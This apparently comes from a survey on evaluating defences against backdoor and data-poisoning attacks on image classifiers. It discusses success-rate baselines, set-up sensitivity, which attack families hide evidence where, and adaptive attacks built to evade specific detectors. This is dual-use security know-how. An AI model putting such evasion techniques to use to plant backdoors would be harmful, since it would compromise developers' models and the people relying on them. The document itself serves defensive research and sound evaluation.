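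The size of the dataset affects an attack's success rate even when the percentage poisoned stays the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept that percentage at 1% and varied the dataset from 500 images to 50,000. As the dataset grew, the success rate of Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack rose from 6% to 92%, while that of convex polytope, an attack that surrounds a single target photograph with poison in feature space, fell from 100% to 26%.

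More poison also does not always make a test harder for the defence. Wu and colleagues studied four defences that fine-tune the model on trusted images, including fine-pruning and NAD. As the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 increased, the ASR after these defences typically rose, then fell sharply. With the label-consistent attack at a 5% rate, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the trusted images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

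At a 10% poisoning rate, the entire target class was poisoned, so the model had probably stopped recognising many ordinary images of that class, which would explain most of the drop to 92%. Testing only at this rate would make fine-tuning look more effective than it is against an attacker who poisons less of the data.

### The ASR of a clean model

Even a clean model puts some triggered images in the target class, because it confuses similar classes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured this on CIFAR-10 while studying FLIP, an attack that changes labels but not the training images. A model trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A defence that leaves an attack success rate of 6% may therefore have completely removed a dog-to-cat backdoor, but not a truck-to-deer one.

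*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) reports this floor as a separate figure, the "ASR-Baseline". *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a study of text classifiers, instead proposes subtracting it:

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \big|\mathrm{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \mathrm{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\big|,$$

where $f_p$ is the model trained on poisoned data, $f_c$ is one trained on clean data and $T_p$ is the set of triggered test inputs. The correction can be large. In that study, the trigger was not responsible for most of the misclassifications that earlier work had counted as successes for stealthy text attacks.

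The absolute value causes a problem if researchers use the formula after a defence. Suppose a clean model has an ASR of 6.1% and a repaired model has 2%. The formula gives 4.1 points, which suggests that part of the backdoor remains, even though the repaired model makes this mistake less often than the clean one. A signed difference avoids this. A defence can also raise a clean model's ASR by making the model less accurate, so the best comparison is with a clean model that has gone through the same defence.

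An attack with an ASR well above the floor can be a threat even if its ASR is far from 100%. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) observes that most attacks aim for a very high ASR, and that this has influenced how researchers design and test defences.

### The same attack in a different set-up

Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in settings close to the original papers', then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Each figure is the share of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded.

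| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training with data augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Network pre-trained on CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |

Some of these changes affect an attack's success more than many defences do. Feature collision almost stops working on ResNet-18, a newer network than the original experiments used. A paper that introduced a defence and switched to ResNet-18 at the same time could easily credit the defence with the whole improvement.

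The 1% for the label-consistent attack probably has a simpler cause. Schwarzschild and colleagues put one small patch in the lower right corner, and Turner and colleagues had already found that flipping and cropping defeat a patch in a single corner but not patches in all four. Dey and Islam likewise measured an ASR of 32% for FLIP with a patch in one corner, while the original paper reported 99.9% with patches in four. They drew no conclusions about defences from the one-corner version. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the general rule that anyone who proposes a defence must ensure that attacks fail because the defence works and not because the attacks were applied incorrectly.

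Training from scratch can also reverse the ranking of attacks. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials when the victim fine-tuned a frozen network that the attacker knew, but in about 2% when the victim trained from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of trials when the victim trained from scratch. Researchers would therefore learn little from testing a defence against Bullseye Polytope on models trained from scratch.

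### Settings, repeats and clean data

Most defences have adjustable settings, such as how many images to delete. Abad and colleagues recommend either using the default settings for every defence or tuning each one with the same effort. Otherwise, a new defence tuned on the test data will have an advantage over older ones whose settings were chosen for other datasets.

A defence can also do badly because someone has misused it. Dey and Islam first used SPECTRE to delete the 2,728 highest-scoring images in the whole training set, which removed 23% of the poison. But SPECTRE's scores can only be compared within a class. When they deleted the same number of images from the class that held nearly all the poison, they removed about 80% of it. A real defender would not know which class that was, so Dey and Islam settled on deleting an equal share of every class, which is how SPECTRE is meant to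 work.

They also show why a detection score cannot replace retraining. One common score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. It depends on the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only the examples at the top. For the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, had an AUROC of 0.959, slightly better than the 0.951 of their own method. But after each method had deleted the same number of images, the retrained model had an ASR of 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with theirs.

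Small numbers of trials leave a lot of room for chance. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the standard error of its measured success rate over $N$ trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

With $p=0.5$, the standard error of the measured success rate is 16 percentage points for ten trials and five for 100. The repeats should also use different poisoned images. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of images clearly affected four dirty-label attacks at a poisoning rate of 1%, but had much less effect at 10%. In those attacks, picking the images a clean model was least sure about generally worked less well than picking at random, although hard images make clean-label attacks stronger.

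Finally, a defence's effect on clean data matters because developers who use it will often have clean data. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, I-BAU cut average accuracy from about 80% to 40% when there was no poison to remove. On ImageNet, NAD reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer for every picture. The ASR of such a model is 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. This may be why NAD's average ASR on ImageNet was close to 50% at most poisoning rates. If so, that average is not evidence of partial protection.

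### Choosing attacks by what they hide

Testing a defence against ten patch attacks that use wrong labels mostly tests the same assumptions ten times. It also takes a lot of computing time; Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of it for their experiments. They recommend choosing attacks that are hidden in different places. A defence might look for evidence in the labels, the pixels, the deep features or the weights, and the test is easy if the attack isn't designed to hide the evidence there.

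Tajalli and colleagues' measurements help with this choice. They summarise how visible each family of attacks is in three of these places:

| Family | Attacks tested | Pixels | Deep features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blend | BadNets, Blend | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Imperceptible trigger | WaNet, BppAttack | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive | Adaptive-Patch, Adaptive-Blend | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
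| Clean-label | Narcissus, Grond | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or weights | DFST, DFBA | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

No family of attacks is stealthy in every respect. Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct, but one of them, Narcissus, makes large changes to the pixels, especially at test time, when the attacker strengthens the trigger. The clean-label family's low score for traces in the weights is largely due to Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace there. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Narcissus left a larger trace in the weights than BadNets did on two of the three measures.

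How well an attack hides also depends on the poisoning rate. At 5%, Narcissus had a silhouette score of 0.49 on CIFAR-10, about the same as BadNets, so its poison formed a clear group. At 0.3%, the score was −0.01, and the ASR was still 99%. Narcissus could therefore be an easy or a hard test of a filter on deep features, depending on the rate.

The weights deserve particular attention because attackers have often ignored them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that most of the attacks resist a particular type of defence. Methods that examine or adjust the weights could stop attacks that hide well in pixels and features, but Checkerboard later survived two of the methods they tested, FT-SAM and ANP.

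Old attacks still belong in a test. Blend dates from 2017, but it remains a useful baseline because Wu and colleagues found that most defences did poorly against it on all four of their datasets. Averaging the results over all the attacks would be a mistake, though. ASD's average ASR over the ten attacks in Zhu and colleagues' comparison would be below 25%, but Narcissus and PCBA still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and an attacker who knew about the defence would use one of them.

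### Why a fixed list is not enough

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. If researchers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

A list of existing attacks cannot meet this definition. Qi and colleagues designed Adaptive-Blend to get past filters that rely on latent separation, so it is adaptive against those filters, but it is a fixed attack against defences based on training loss or weights.

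Dey and Islam show that a defence can do much worse when the attacker plans for it. They compared two ways of finding wrong labels using features from a public network. The first checks whether an image is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average, and the second checks whether its nearest neighbours have different labels. The first was usually better against the ordinary FLIP attack. They then let the attacker choose which labels to change to evade the first check. On the dog-to-cat attack, the first check found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the second found 58.5% of them. At one level of stealth, the attacker could make 579 changes that the first check would miss, but only five that the second would miss.

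However, switching to the second check did not solve the problem. After retraining, the attack success rates with the two checks were 24% and 22%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. The attacker was also weaker than it could have been, because it chose which labels to change but not what to change them to.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, images altered at test time to fool a finished model, have more experience with this problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and they conclude that nobody can automate the process. There is little reason to expect backdoor defences to be easier to evaluate, so the 58% of papers that consider an adaptive attacker may include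 many defences that would fail against a more determined one.

### Attackers who know too much

One objection is that some of these attackers are unrealistic. Sleeper Agent's attacker has the victim's training data, for example, and Hidden Trigger's needs to know the victim's network. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) lists impractical threat models among the field's main problems, giving the example of attacks that require control over the entire training set.

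The same researchers also call for more tests with adaptive attackers, and argue that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. These positions are compatible because an attacker can learn about a defence from a published paper, or find out which public network a company uses, without becoming able to alter more of the company's data. A test can therefore reasonably assume an attacker who knows more than most real attackers do, but the number of images they can poison should match the situation the defence is for.

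Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to estimate that number for a developer who collects pictures from the web. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. By this rough standard, someone who controls one popular site might poison a tenth of a class. Narcissus and Checkerboard needed far less than that on CIFAR-10, but Checkerboard needed 40% of a class on IN-100, which would be much harder to achieve. On a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, a tenth of one class is 0.01% of the training set, far below the rates in most tests.

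A test that assumes a stronger attacker than expected is still useful if researchers interpret it correctly. A defence that stops a well-informed attacker should normally also stop one with the same control over the data but less knowledge. Failure is harder to interpret, because the defence might still be good enough against the attackers a particular developer will face. In ASSET's results, an attacker with full knowledge got much of the poison past the defence, but one who expected the wrong architecture did not. Reporting both results lets developers judge which attacker is closer to those they will face.

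The objection is also weaker than it was a few years ago, because Checkerboard's attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor the rest of the training data. If a defence fails against Checkerboard on CIFAR-10, excessive attacker knowledge cannot be the reason.
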